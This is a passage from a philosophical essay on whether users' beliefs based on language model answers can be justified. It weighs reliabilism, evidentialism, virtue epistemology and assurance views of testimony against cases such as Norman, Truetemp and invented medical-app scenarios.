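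One proposed rule is to classify the way a belief was formed as common sense would. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an experiment by Martin Jönsson in which people watched clips of characters reaching conclusions and largely agreed on how to describe the characters' methods. Their estimates of how reliable these methods were also correlated with their judgments about whether the beliefs were justified. But if asked how our user found out about the botanist, most people would probably say "by asking a chatbot". That type is too broad, because it groups the answer about the botanist with an answer about the capital of France. Conee and Feldman make the same complaint about common-sense types in general. A quick glance can justify the belief that there is a tree in the garden, but not a belief about how many leaves it has.

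James Beebe's statistical rule is to start with a broad type and divide it until further division would make no difference to how often the resulting beliefs are true. This rightly separates questions about capitals from questions about obscure people. However, Dutant and Olsson object that the rule either fails to pick out a single type or makes reliability the same thing as truth. The second problem could arise with a model at temperature zero. If it always gives the same answer to the same question, we can keep dividing until each question has its own type, which is either 100% or 0% reliable. Every true belief then counts as justified, including lucky ones.

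Conee and Feldman use an example to show why very narrow process types give bad results. Jones has decided that nine is the magic number for elms. He counts the notches along the edge of a leaf, divides by six, gets nine and concludes that the tree is an elm. If only elms have leaves like this, his process, described narrowly enough, is perfectly reliable, but his belief isn't justified.

Jack Lyons has a more promising rule, which identifies a process by the procedure the mind follows and the variables that affect it in a lawlike way, such as the lighting when someone recognises an object. For a model, comparable variables might include how often a topic appears in the training text, how the user words the question and whether the model can search. Answering questions about this particular botanist would not be its own type of process, because models handle them in the same way as questions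 about equally obscure botanists. Lyons's theory concerns processes in the believer's mind, so applying it here assumes that the model is part of the process.

Juan Comesaña would include the user's evidence in the process type. The process would then be believing that the botanist was born in Leeds on the basis of the model's answer and anything else the user relied on. A user who also relied on a parish record would be using a different process from one who relied only on the answer. Matheson (2015), in *Is there a well-founded solution to the generality problem?*, argues that Comesaña's proposal does not solve the problem and leads to new wrong verdicts.

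Mark Heller instead holds that the context in which someone calls a process reliable determines the type. This works when a doctor asks whether a model is reliable on drug interactions, because the doctor has specified the type. Conee and Feldman reply that context rarely narrows the type down this much, and that speakers can be wrong about which process someone used. A colleague might call the doctor's belief unjustified, assuming that the model answered from its training, when it had looked the answer up in a current database.

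The philosopher Bishop argues that some version of the problem affects every plausible theory of justification. Someone who defends a belief by saying they formed it reliably must too explain why that description of the process is the relevant one. This matters for the milder version of the ungroundedness thesis, on which a model's record, but not its output, can justify a user's belief. A user who cites the model's record of 92% still has to explain why that is the right record for a question about the botanist.

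None of these proposals is a complete solution, but Lyons's is the most helpful for language models because it divides processes by what makes them more or less accurate. It also implies that a product's name is a poor description of a process, since a developer can replace the model without changing the name. Weather forecasting has similarly become more reliable over the years under the same name.

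The problem is less severe for degrees of confidence than for outright belief. Some reliabilists hold that a degree of confidence is justified if it comes from a well-calibrated process, one in which claims given 60% confidence are true about 60% of the time, and likewise for other levels. The user could then be justified in being 60% confident that the botanist was born in Leeds without being justified in believing it outright.

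But good calibration is not enough either. Someone who gets 92% of answers right and is 92% confident in every one is well calibrated overall, but ignores an obvious difference between topics. The Brier score, another measure of accuracy, penalises this. It is the squared difference between a person's confidence in a statement and 1 if the statement is true, or 0 if it is false, so lower scores are better. Suppose 82% of the questions are about capitals, where the person is right 99% of the time, and the rest are about obscure people, where the person is right 60% of the time. Being 92% confident in every answer gives an average score of about 0.074, while matching confidence to the accuracy on each topic gives about 0.051.

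### Could the belief easily have been false?

A belief can come from a reliable process and still, like the beliefs in Gettier's examples, be true only by luck. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* gives Bertrand Russell's example of someone who looks at a clock at noon and correctly believes that it is noon, although the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. To explain why this is not knowledge, philosophers have proposed two conditions. A belief is sensitive if the person would not have held it, using the same method, had it been false. It is safe if the person could not easily have held it falsely. With B(p) for "the person believes p", and □→ for "if it were the case that …, it would be the case that …", we can write Robert Nozick's version of sensitivity and Ernest Sosa's version of safety like this:

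Sensitivity: not-p □→ not-B(p)

Safety: B(p) □→ p

The belief about the clock fails both tests, because if the person had looked at the same clock a few minutes earlier or later, they would have falsely believed it was noon.

A belief can be safe without being sensitive. Suppose a model that cannot search always answers that a local clinic opens on Saturdays. The clinic has done so for thirty years, and nobody has considered changing this. A user's belief in the answer is safe because it could not easily have been false. But if the clinic had ended its Saturday hours last month, the model would have given the same answer, so the belief isn't sensitive. As Reynolds explains, training can preserve the effects of earlier checks and corrections, but once it has ended, a new fact can affect the output only through something like a search or a measurement.

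Sampling makes safety harder to assess. Suppose a user asks whether two medicines interact and gets the correct answer, "yes", but the model would answer "yes" in only six of ten runs. Whether the user's belief is safe depends partly on what happens in the other four. If the model answers "I don't know" in those runs and the user forms no belief, they don't make the belief unsafe, because safety rules out only cases in which the user would have believed something false.

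If the model answers "no" in the other four runs, the user's belief that the medicines interact still, surprisingly, counts as safe on the simplest definition of safety. Whether they interact depends on their chemistry, which could not easily have been different, so the belief is true in every nearby case in which the user holds it. Schwarz makes this objection in general terms in *Epistemic luck*, pointing out that any true belief about a matter that could not easily have been otherwise is automatically safe, even if it is true by luck. Nelson's belief in a mathematical truth is an example.

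Duncan Pritchard's version of safety can avoid this result. To deal with necessary truths, Pritchard would also require that the person could not easily have formed a different, false belief by the same method. The other four runs then make the user's belief unsafe, because a different random draw could easily have led the user to believe, falsely, that the medicines do not interact. This seems right, but it raises the question of which other beliefs to consider. *A Dilemma for Globalized Safety* (Zhao 2021) uses one case of a lucky true belief and one case of knowledge to argue against existing answers. Sampling at least provides a clear starting point, because beliefs based on the model's other answers to the same question must surely count.

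Sensitivity has a similar problem. Besides sensitivity, Nozick required that the person would believe the proposition if it were true, and four runs in ten violate this. *Sensitivity theory and the individuation of belief-formation methods* argues that Nozick's two requirements conflict, because one requires distinguishing methods finely and the other requires grouping them broadly.

Asking repeatedly and believing the majority is a different method, and it can be safer. If the only answers are "yes" and "no" and each run has an independent 60% chance of being right, the majority of 11 runs is right about 75% of the time, and the majority of 101 runs about 98% of the time. But if each run has a 60% chance of being wrong, the majority of 101 runs is wrong about 98% of the time. Ten runs are too few to show which situation the user is in. Six "yes" answers out of ten are compatible, at the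 95% level, with a model that answers "yes" anywhere from about 26% to 88% of the time.

A consistent answer is not necessarily safe either. At temperature zero, all ten runs may give the same answer, just as a stopped clock always shows the same time. A belief based on that answer is still unsafe if the user could easily have formed a false belief by wording the question slightly differently or asking about another pair of medicines.

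Timothy Williamson and Pritchard disagree about how much risk of error is compatible with knowledge. Williamson allows no false beliefs in any close case. Pritchard allows a few, but none in the closest cases, and a different random draw is about as close as a case can be. It is more sensible to read both as ruling out only errors that could easily have happened, which would include an error with a probability of four in ten but not one in a million. On a stricter reading, nobody could know anything from sampled text, because sampling usually leaves wrong answers with some probability, however small. It would also be hard to learn anything from a pharmacist, who might misspeak on a rare occasion. The original 90% "yes" about the woman's two medicines falls between the two probabilities. A process that is right 90% of the time may well be reliable enough to justify her belief, yet leave too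 much risk of error for knowledge.

Sosa later proposed a different test, on which a belief counts as knowledge if it is correct because of the believer's competence. He calls such a belief apt. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) applies this test to cases where a model takes the correct action but explains it incorrectly, and concludes that outputs can be accurate without being apt. An incorrect explanation is a reason to distrust the model's explanations, but it is weaker evidence that the action succeeded by luck, since fluent speakers often form a sentence correctly and then state the wrong grammatical rule for it.

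### Reliable without reflection

Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, accepts that models increasingly satisfy the reliabilist standard, but denies that this is enough for knowledge in the full sense. Full knowledge also requires reflective justification, which is access to the reasons that make a belief well founded. For example, someone who has followed the proof that transfinite numbers exist has reflective justification, whereas someone who only trusts mathematicians does not. Hila argues that models also lack it because they cannot evaluate the grounds for their output. In his view, they reliably pass on information that people have already justified.

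Hila doesn't expect everyone to justify everything reflectively. Commuters cross a bridge without checking the engineering, and the engineers themselves rely on equations that others have proved. This division of labour works only if people apply the reflective standard in their own fields and assess the reliability of their sources in others. Hila sees four dangers in relying on models instead:

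- People stop gathering evidence and checking their sources.
- They have less incentive to learn a subject if a model can do the work.
- Ignorance spreads, including within professions.
- Errors spread through organisations whose members can no longer recognise them.

These dangers could reinforce one another. If fewer people reasoned things through, models would have less reliable text to learn from, which would make their answers worse. Hila proposes guidelines for individuals, norms within institutions and, where necessary, rules imposed by organisations or law. But Hila allows that the problem might partly correct itself, since a shortage of reliable knowledge would give people new reasons to think for themselves.

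Hila argues that this could happen but offers no measurements showing that it is happening. The claim that models only pass on what people have already justified no longer holds in general, because in 2026 models proved theorems that nobody had justified before.

Even a reliabilist who rejects Hila's standard for knowledge should take the dangers seriously, because the user's filtering is part of the process that forms the belief, and relying on a reliable model can weaken that filtering over time. In the earlier invented example, the model was 92% accurate, but a knowledgeable user rejected enough of its errors that about 96% of the beliefs the user formed were true. If years of reliance eroded the user's knowledge and the user began to accept everything, only 92% of those beliefs would be true, even though the model hadn't changed.

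### Why reliabilism rules out both extremes

If reliabilism is true, the three-digit sums refute the ungroundedness thesis. A capable model gets nearly all of them right, so a user who believes its answers and has no reason to doubt them is justified. This is so even if the user has never checked an answer, so the milder version of the thesis is false too. On Goldman's theory, a record of success can show that a process is reliable, but users don't need to know the record for the process to justify their beliefs.

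Defenders of the thesis might reply that the relevant process is "believing text that a machine predicted", which covers every model and every topic. But by the same reasoning, someone who looks up a dose in a drug reference is "believing something in print", which also covers believing horoscopes. If we may distinguish drug references from horoscopes because they are more accurate, we may also distinguish a model's answers to sums from its answers about the lives of obscure botanists.

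The same distinction rules out blanket trust. A model's success with sums does not justify believing its answer about the botanist, and its success with one wording of a question may not carry over to another. A high score for one model also does not support trusting a different model, or the same model without its search tool. Someone who believes all of these answers with equal confidence will have some justified beliefs and some unjustified ones, and may not know which are which. Reliabilists accept this consequence. Critics who think that justification must depend on reasons available to the believer see it as a sign that the theory leaves something out.

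## Objections from theories that require more than reliability

Some philosophers deny that reliability is enough for justification, and others deny that it is necessary. Both groups argue from imaginary cases devised before language models existed, but some people who use these models are in closely similar situations.

### Norman, Truetemp and the evil demon

In 1980, Laurence BonJour described an imaginary man, Norman, who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence about whether such powers exist or whether he has one. One day Norman finds himself believing, correctly, that the President is in New York City. Simple process reliabilism implies that his belief is justified. BonJour thinks it is not, because from Norman's point of view it is no better than a hunch.

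Hauptli (2013), in *Supplement to Lectures on BonJour's Structure of Empirical Knowledge*, describes two further points from BonJour's 1985 book. An observer who knew about Norman's power could use him like a thermometer to learn where the President is, but Norman can't use himself this way. Suppose Norman also believes, on ordinary grounds, that the Attorney General is in Chicago. BonJour argues that if Norman had to bet on either this belief or his belief about the President, it would be rational to choose the one about the Attorney General.

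In a similar case that Keith Lehrer published in 1990, a surgeon secretly implants a thermometer in Mr Truetemp's head, along with a device that turns its readings into thoughts. Truetemp thinks that it is 104 degrees. He is right, but he has no idea why he thinks so and never checks. Lehrer concludes that Truetemp has correct information but not knowledge.

A user who trusts a highly reliable model without any evidence that it is reliable is in a similar position to Norman. Suppose Nora, who has never heard of language models, finds a tablet with a box for typing questions. She asks whether her two medicines interact, the model answers "yes", and she believes it. The answer is correct, as are 99% of the model's answers to such questions. If Norman's belief isn't justified, it is hard to see how Nora's could be.

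Norman's belief simply appears, whereas Nora knows where hers came from. She also knows that people rarely build devices to answer questions at random, so she has at least a little evidence for the answer. But knowing the source also means she could ask who made the device and how well it works, so her failure to ask is harder to excuse.

A nurse who has read hundreds of a model's answers might believe, because of one of them, that a certain antibiotic is dangerous with a blood thinner, but not remember where she learned it. This case is more realistic than an exact counterpart of Truetemp, which would need an implant that delivered a model's answers as thoughts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar example of Goldman's, in which Sally read in a good newspaper that broccoli is healthy but has forgotten the article. Her belief still seems justified, because it came from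 a good source. The nurse's belief may be justified too, if the model was good. Unlike Truetemp, she also has general evidence that what she seems to remember is usually true.

The "new evil demon problem", which Lehrer and Stewart Cohen raised in the 1980s, challenges the idea that justification requires reliability. In their example, a demon gives people experiences exactly like ours, but the objects they seem to see do not exist. Their perception is unreliable, yet the beliefs they form from it seem just as justified as ours.

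A version of this problem can arise for models without a demon. Ana and Ben use the same medical app, have read the same tests of it, and have each checked many of its answers and found nearly all of them right. Overnight, a faulty update reaches Ben's phone, and his copy is now wrong about most drug interactions. Both ask the same question about the same medicines, and both get the answer "yes". Ben's belief comes from an unreliable source, but it seems as reasonable as Ana's.

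### What evidence does an ordinary user have?

Conee and Feldman, who pressed the generality problem against reliabilism, defend a rival theory called evidentialism. On this theory, a belief is justified if and only if it fits the evidence the person has at the time. This gives the intuitive answer in each case. Norman and Truetemp have no evidence for their beliefs, so those beliefs aren't justified. Ana and Ben have the same evidence, so their beliefs are equally justified.

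Most users are in a better position than Nora, because they have several kinds of evidence. The best is a record of answers they have checked against something else, though a short record proves little. If a user checks 20 answers chosen at random and all are right, the model's error rate could still be as high as about 14%, at the 95% confidence level. After 200 correct answers, that upper limit falls to about 1.5%.

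Many users have no such record, even if they feel they do. The Stanford entry gives Jonathan Vogel's example of Roxanne, who believes whatever her fuel gauge shows. Each time she looks, she notes that the gauge reads "full" and that the tank is full, though she has never checked the tank in any other way. After many such readings, she concludes that the gauge is accurate. Similarly, a user who has believed every answer may remember the model as always having been right. That memory is no evidence that the model is accurate, because she would have it even if half the answers were wrong.

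Even a genuine record of reliability may not extend to new topics. Magnus discusses the common strategy of testing a source on what one already knows and then trusting it on the rest. It would be a coincidence if an ordinary source became unreliable exactly where the reader's knowledge ended. But Magnus found that ChatGPT 3.5 could explain a well-known argument in the philosophy of science quite well and then get a closely related but obscure thesis badly wrong. A model may be more likely to fail where the user's knowledge ends, because the user and the training text often both have little information on topics that few people write about.

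Published tests cover more questions than one person can check, but they concern a particular version of a model. Schneider (2024) argues in *Chatbot Epistemology* that findings about one version do not extend to its successors without further study, and that ordinary users may not notice a change. This matters in Ben's case. Old tests can still be evidence about a new version, though weaker evidence, and how much weaker depends on what changed. A new edition of a drug reference is a different text too, but readers can reasonably expect it to be about as good as the last one if the same publisher produced it in the same way.

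Users also judge the answer itself. They have good reason to reject an answer that contradicts itself or something they know. But an answer's being coherent and well written gives them very little reason to accept it, because a model's wrong answers usually are too. Suppose 98% of a model's correct answers and 97% of its wrong ones are well written. A user who was 90% confident in an answer should become only about 90.1% confident after noticing that it is well written.

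Experiments suggest that people give such features more weight than this. In *Beyond "Made with AI"*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 81 people to judge fluent summaries, some accurate and some fabricated. With no further cue, participants rated the fabricated summaries 6.28 on average and the accurate ones 5.78, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the answers were no more accurate. The models in that study are now old, but the problem arises whenever right and wrong answers look alike, even if errors are rare.

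A citation can be excellent evidence if the user opens it and finds the claim there, but its presence alone is much weaker evidence. In an experiment described in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked ChatGPT their own questions and rated how much they trusted the answers. The researchers added citations after the model had answered, and some participants saw links taken at random from other people's questions. Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the links were random, though they trusted answers with relevant links more than those with random ones. They used the mouse to inspect the citations for only 193 of 1,976 answers, about 10%.

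Even genuine supporting sources can be a poor guide to whether an answer is right. Zhang and colleagues also had software search for support for 200 answers from a small model, GPT-4o mini. In random pairs of one wrong and one right answer, the wrong one had weaker support only 47% of the time, slightly worse than chance. One reason is that many pages support popular misconceptions. Checking whether five runs of the model contradicted one another did somewhat better, identifying the wrong answer 60% of the time.

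Schneider sets a higher standard than evidentialism needs. The kind of internalism that Schneider considers most natural for everyday users requires them to be able to tell, or to trust experts who can tell, how the model generated an output, where its reasons came from, that nobody had tampered with it, and how to trace an error. Schneider concludes that ordinary users can't meet this standard. But most people couldn't meet a similar standard for their own eyesight, or for a pharmacist's memory. People can have evidence that a source is usually right without being able to explain why. They knew that willow bark relieved pain long before anyone could explain how.

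### Whose ability explains the true belief?

Sosa's idea of apt belief belongs to virtue epistemology, which John Greco also defends. This approach treats knowledge as success through ability. An archer, for example, deserves credit for hitting the target through skill, but not for hitting it only because of a lucky gust.

*On Mr Truetemp's Lack of Virtue* uses this idea to explain what is wrong with Truetemp's belief. An archer becomes skilled through practice and instruction, but Truetemp has never practised detecting the temperature. He also lacks virtues of character, such as the curiosity to ask why he keeps thinking about it. This isn't his fault, since the surgery made him accept the thoughts without reflection, but his belief still doesn't come from any virtue. The requirement of practice can't apply to every ability, because people see and remember without instruction. It is more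 plausible for new instruments, and Nora doesn't meet it, because she has never learned which of the tablet's answers to trust.

The model, the people who trained it and the doctors who recorded the interaction explain much more of Nora's success than she does. If that meant she didn't know that the medicines interact, then much of what people learn from one another wouldn't be knowledge either. In Jennifer Lackey's example, Morris arrives at the railway station in Chicago and asks the first adult he sees for directions to the Sears Tower. The stranger knows the city well and gives perfect directions. Morris seems to know where the tower is, even though the stranger's ability explains almost all of Morris's success.

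Greco replies that credit can be shared. If a footballer makes a brilliant pass and a teammate taps the ball into an empty net, the passer deserves more of the credit, but the scorer deserves some. Morris also contributed something. He chose an adult over a small child, understood the answer, and would probably have doubted it if the stranger had been giggling or had sent him to another city.

Lackey argues that this makes credit too easy to earn. Suppose Henry drives through an area full of convincing barn façades and happens to look at the only real barn. He believes it is a barn, and his good eyesight helps explain why he is right, but many philosophers deny that he knows. If a small contribution from one's own ability is enough for knowledge, it is hard to see why Henry lacks it. Duncan Pritchard responds by requiring safety as well as ability. On that view, a user who asks about the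 one rare drug that a model happens to get right would not know the answer, however skilfully she questioned it.

The comparison with Morris shows what ability the user needs. Morris has spent a lifetime learning to tell whether strangers are confused, joking or unsure. Much of that skill is useless with a model, and some of it is misleading. Magnus points out that people who write like physicists have usually learned some physics, but a model's ability to imitate the style isn't a sign that its claims are correct. Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues, in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, add that smooth, humanlike conversation can make users trust a model more than they should. In March 2023 one of them asked when the *Mona Lisa* was painted. Google's search page showed 1503, but ChatGPT answered 1802. Someone who knows roughly when Leonardo lived would reject ChatGPT's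 answer at once, but other users would have only its style to judge it by.

Users can therefore earn a share of the credit by learning where a model fails, which questions it handles well and when to look further. Effort alone does not earn that credit. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people answered difficult medical questions with a model's help. One participant reported carefully checking information on the web and feeling very confident in the final answers, but got only half of them right. This person may have been conscientious but lacked the ability to turn that care into true beliefs.

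### How reliabilists reply

Goldman's condition about defeaters deals with some cases of this kind. BonJour begins with clairvoyants who have reasons for doubt. Casper has tried to confirm his power and failed, and Maud's friends have given her massive evidence that no such power exists. Neither is justified on Goldman's theory, since both would give up their beliefs if they thought the evidence through. A user who has repeatedly caught a model inventing references is in a similar position when the model supplies another reference.

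Norman's case is harder to answer, because BonJour stipulates that he has no evidence either way. *Norman and Truetemp Revisited Reliabilistically* (2016) argues that several other reliabilist replies fail and that the best one appeals to higher-order defeat. This kind of defeat comes from doubts about how a belief arose rather than about its subject. A normal adult who finds himself believing something about the President, with no idea where the belief came from, arguably has such a doubt. Nora might have a weaker doubt of this kind about the tablet, because devices that answer questions are much more familiar than clairvoyance.

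Others question the cases themselves. *Reliabilism, truetemp and new perceptual faculties* argues that Lehrer leaves out so much about Truetemp that readers make mistaken assumptions about his situation. Zalabardo's *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem* argues that BonJour relies on a highly questionable idea of epistemic responsibility. Hauptli quotes an example from Robert Fogelin that supports this objection. People can tell without looking that their legs are slightly apart, although most of them have never heard of the sense that informs them, let alone reflected on whether it is reliable.

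Another of BonJour's cases shows that a no-defeater condition needs careful wording. Cecil, a historian, answers a question correctly by reliable methods. He also owns a crystal ball that is generally right about such questions but would have been wrong about this one. If an unused reliable process defeats a belief whenever using the process would have led the person to abandon the belief, then Cecil's research doesn't justify his conclusion, because the ball would have changed his mind. This matters more now that many historians have a fairly reliable language model on their phones. Surely a historian's archival work can't be undermined by a mistaken answer that the historian never asked the model for. Goldman can avoid this result by counting only processes that assess evidence the person already has.

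It is not always clear what evidence a person has. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), speakers of English, German and Chinese rated the accuracy of a statement before and after reading a model's response to it. Most forms of pushback did not reliably convey that the statement was inaccurate, because the model was indirect or mixed its correction with agreement. Suppose Nora misses such a correction and keeps her belief. Goldman could say that her belief is defeated, because reading the response properly would have led her to give it up. Conee and Feldman hold that evidence consists of mental states, so a correction she never took in is not part of her evidence. On their view she may still be justified, at least until she rereads the response.

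Reliabilists need a different reply to the demon problem. Juan Comesaña distinguishes between reliability in the believer's own world and reliability in ours. Perception is reliable in our world, so in one sense the demon's victims are justified. This doesn't help Ben, whose model is unreliable in our world. A better reply for him is that a process justifies beliefs if it is reliable in normal conditions, and a faulty update is not normal. But it is hard to say what is normal for a product that its developer changes every few weeks. Other reliabilists accept that beliefs like Ben's are unjustified and say only that he is blameless.

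Reliabilists can also say that Nora has something less than full justification. Some philosophers use "entitlement" for a right to hold a belief even without being able to give reasons for it. Peter Graham explains entitlement in terms of proper function. Roughly, people are entitled to a belief if it comes from a process that has the function of producing true beliefs and is working as it should. Reliabilists can make a similar compromise using Sosa's distinction between reflective knowledge and animal knowledge, which requires no reflection. Nora might have entitlement or animal knowledge, while Ana also has reasons she can give.

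On Graham's account, however, reliability alone might not entitle Nora to her belief. People's readiness to believe what they are told developed among human speakers, so reading a model's output may not be a normal condition for exercising it. Even if she is entitled to her belief, she still lacks a good reason to trust the tablet, so BonJour's point about betting applies to her too. If a leaflet she had good reason to trust contradicted the tablet, it would be rational for her to follow the leaflet, even if the tablet was in fact more accurate.

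### Why these theories do not support the ungroundedness thesis

The ungroundedness thesis depends only on how models produce their outputs, whereas the theories in this section make justification depend on the user's situation. Suppose Ana and Nora ask the same model the same question and both get the answer "yes", but only Ana has checked many similar answers. Evidentialists can say that this makes Ana justified and that Nora is not, or only slightly. Virtue epistemologists can say that Ana has a true belief partly because of her skill in using models, whereas Nora's skill contributes almost nothing to hers. If a usually trustworthy friend then mistakenly tells Ana that the app is broken, she loses her justification even though the output hasn't changed.

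Evidentialism agrees with the milder version of the thesis in one respect, since it implies that an output can't justify a belief unless the user has some evidence that connects the output with the facts. But evidentialists can say the same about a thermometer, and many would say it about a stranger's directions. This is a general requirement on learning from a source, and people can meet it for models as they do for thermometers, by finding out how well the models work.

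A critic could still argue that most people have such poor evidence that few of their beliefs based on models are justified. The experiments on fluency and citations give this view some support. But it is a claim about users, and it could be true for medical questions without being true for arithmetic. It could also be true of someone in their first week of using a model but no longer true a year later.

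## Whether a model asserts anything or vouches for it

When a pharmacist tells the woman that her two medicines interact, she gets evidence, much as she would from a printed reference. Some philosophers think she also gets something that no book can give her, because the pharmacist takes responsibility for the truth of the statement. If they are right, and nobody takes that responsibility for a model's output, users don't get from models one kind of justification that they regularly get from people.

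### What assertion requires

Asserting something takes more than uttering a sentence. Williams and Bayne (2024) point out in *Chatting with Bots* that someone can say "N'djamena is the capital of Chad" to practise their pronunciation or test a microphone.

One view is that what's missing is intention. On an influential account by Paul Grice, the speaker intends the hearer to form a belief, to recognise this intention, and to form the belief partly because of that recognition. The pharmacist meets these conditions, but ants that happened to trace the sentence about N'djamena in the sand would not. Liars assert things they don't believe, which counts against some early accounts that also required speakers to believe what they assert. A weaker requirement is that the speaker be able to believe or disbelieve the statement.

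Other accounts focus on the commitments people take on when they assert something. They should be ready to explain and defend it, shouldn't contradict it a moment later, and should withdraw it if it turns out to be unsupported. Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, adds that speakers have these obligations to particular people. If you tell a friend that the bank is open on Sundays, you owe it to that friend, but not to a stranger across town, to have a good reason for saying so.

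Many philosophers think that assertion has its own rules, as chess does. They disagree about whether the main rule is to assert only what you know, what you believe, what you have justification for, or what is true. Whichever it is, the rule has to apply to the speaker. Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that it applies only if others can sanction the speaker for breaking it.

### The assurance view

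According to the assurance view, a hearer's belief is justified at least partly by the speaker's assurance that it is true, and this assurance is not evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which lists Richard Moran and Edward Hinchman among the view's defenders, explains the argument with an example. A fingerprint you leave in an ice cream shop is evidence that you were there, whether or not you meant to leave it, but an assurance supports a statement only because the speaker intends it to.

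Hinchman defines telling in a way that builds in this intention. A speaker tells a hearer that something is so if and only if the hearer recognises that the speaker, in asserting it, intends three things:

1. The hearer will gain access to a reason to believe it.
2. The hearer will recognise the first intention.
3. The hearer will gain access to the reason as a direct result of recognising that intention.

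If models have no intentions, they never tell anyone anything in this sense. But the definition also seems to exclude some human conversations. Research in developmental psychology suggests that children usually can't recognise intentions about other people's mental states until they are five or six, yet younger children surely learn from what their parents tell them.

Jennifer Lackey's objection is more relevant to users of models. Suppose your friend tells you that the ice cream shop is open, and Evelyn overhears. Evelyn knows your friend as well as you do and is just as good at judging whether people are telling the truth. Your friend has assured only you, but it is hard to see why your belief would be better justified than Evelyn's.

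A defender of the assurance view could reply that if the shop turns out to be closed, you can complain to your friend, but Evelyn can't. That difference is real, but it concerns what your friend owes you and doesn't make the shop any more likely to be open. The defender could also say that Evelyn's belief is justified by evidence rather than by an assurance. But the defender would then be conceding that someone can learn what a speaker says without receiving an assurance.

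Your friend probably took some care because the person they were speaking to could complain. Evelyn benefits from that care even though your friend didn't owe it to her. A user of a model is in a position like Evelyn's, but without this benefit. If a model gives no one an assurance, its users need some other reason to think its outputs are accurate, such as its training or its record.

### Would it matter to a model if it were wrong?

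Butlin and Viebahn set two requirements for assertion. A system's outputs must have the function of describing how things are, and those who interact with the system must be able to sanction it. In their view, a model trained only to predict text fails the first requirement. A model with further training for "groundedness" or "correctness" may meet it but still fails the second.

Williams and Bayne report that, for Butlin and Viebahn, a speaker can be sanctioned only if three conditions are met. Others must keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker must be sensitive to this, and losing credibility must be bad for it. People keep track of how reliable models are, and their judgments shape a model during preference tuning, so some models may meet the first two conditions. Butlin and Viebahn think that current models fail the third, because there is little reason to believe that these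 models are conscious or care about anything.

To show why the third condition matters, they imagine a thermometer with a button that people press when a reading is wrong. After enough presses, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. It meets the first two conditions, but it doesn't seem to assert anything about the temperature.

The example supports their account of assertion, but it also suggests that hearers may not lose much when the third condition fails. A pharmacist's concern for her reputation gives customers a reason to believe her because it makes her careful. Recalibration makes the thermometer more accurate even though the thermometer has no such concern, and training can do the same for a model. But the pharmacist's concern also gives her a reason to check a reference book before she answers an unusual question, whereas people recalibrate the thermometer only after they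 notice its mistakes.

### Toddlers, make-believe and AI-testimony

Williams and Bayne accept that models are not full asserters but deny that this settles the question. Some outputs have the function of informing people. Models also seem to switch between different speech acts, which is why users worry about a false sentence in an answer but not in a short story. Models can often defend, explain and retract their outputs, too. Critics doubt that models understand their words, have beliefs and intentions, can reason about a listener's mind, or stand in the right relation to the rules of assertion.

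Williams and Bayne compare models with a toddler who answers "zoo!" when someone asks what she did today. She may only partly understand the word, and she has little idea what her parents know or what she owes them. Williams and Bayne call her a proto-asserter, meaning that she is on the way to being an asserter. They think models are proto-asserters too, but with different strengths and weaknesses. A model may understand many concepts better than a toddler does. Green and Michel reject such middle categories because they hold that asserting, like promising or betting, doesn't come in degrees.

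The comparison with child development is convincing, since children become full asserters gradually. But it doesn't help users decide how much to believe. A parent who hears "zoo!" may confidently conclude that the child went to the zoo, because the parent knows what the child usually means and that a trip was planned. The parent's justification doesn't depend on how close the child is to asserting.

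*Assertion and Belief* (2026) examines whether models have picked up the rules of assertion. It builds on the philosopher G. E. Moore's observation that "It is raining, but I don't believe it is" is a strange thing to assert, even though it could be true. The researchers worked out which of four utterances the models treat an imaginary speaker, Robin, as permitted to make in each of 12 situations. They conclude that the models probably treat Robin as allowed to assert only what she believes, with different rules for when she reads aloud, teases or misspeaks. So models seem to represent a rule that many philosophers have proposed. This doesn't show that their own outputs follow it, since a model could represent the rules of assertion without asserting anything.

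Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, argues that a model's outputs are literally meaningless but have meaning within a game of make-believe. Users treat the chatbot as a character who speaks, as children treat a cardboard box as a fire engine. Yet Mallory holds that chatbots can give people knowledge of the world, and compares them with scientific instruments. As Reynolds notes, an output can be correct in the game but false about the world, so users still need what is correct in the game to match the facts. Williams and Bayne object that fictionalism leaves no deep difference between a chatbot and a calculator. This is a serious objection to a theory of what chatbots are, but it doesn't show that users can't learn from them, since people learn the answers to sums from calculators.

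Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, argues that the concept of testimony was made for humans. It assumes that testifiers have intentions, that others can assess them as rational and responsible, and that people can trust them, not merely rely on them. Even Lackey, whose definition lets hearers receive testimony that nobody intended to give, says elsewhere that we acquire testimonial beliefs from persons. She would therefore probably deny that the woman receives testimony from a model.

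Freiman proposes a separate concept, AI-testimony, with three conditions:

- The content can be true or false.
- The technology generates and delivers it with no other human directly involved.
- People perceive the output as similar to a human's.

The "yes" about the two medicines meets all three conditions. So does a reference to a journal article that doesn't exist, because none of the conditions concerns accuracy. An earlier proposal by Freiman and Boaz Miller, "quasi-testimony", also required the output to conform to a standard like the one that governs human testimony. An invented reference would presumably fail that test. AI-testimony is a reasonable name for a new kind of source, but calling an output AI-testimony doesn't settle whether it justifies belief.

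### The testimony gap

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, draw a stronger conclusion about users. Their argument has four steps:

1. To assert a claim is to take responsibility for justifying it to others.
2. Only a moral agent can take such responsibility.
3. Machines are not moral agents.
4. Machines therefore cannot assert claims, and their outputs do not by themselves give anyone a reason to believe anything.

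The first step comes from the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that the meaning of a claim depends on what else it commits you to. If you claim that a coin is pure copper, you should accept that it conducts electricity and deny that it is aluminium. These commitments extend to action. In one of Brandom's examples, a two-year-old announces that the house is on fire but can't really mean it, because the child doesn't see that this is a reason to grab a favourite toy and run.

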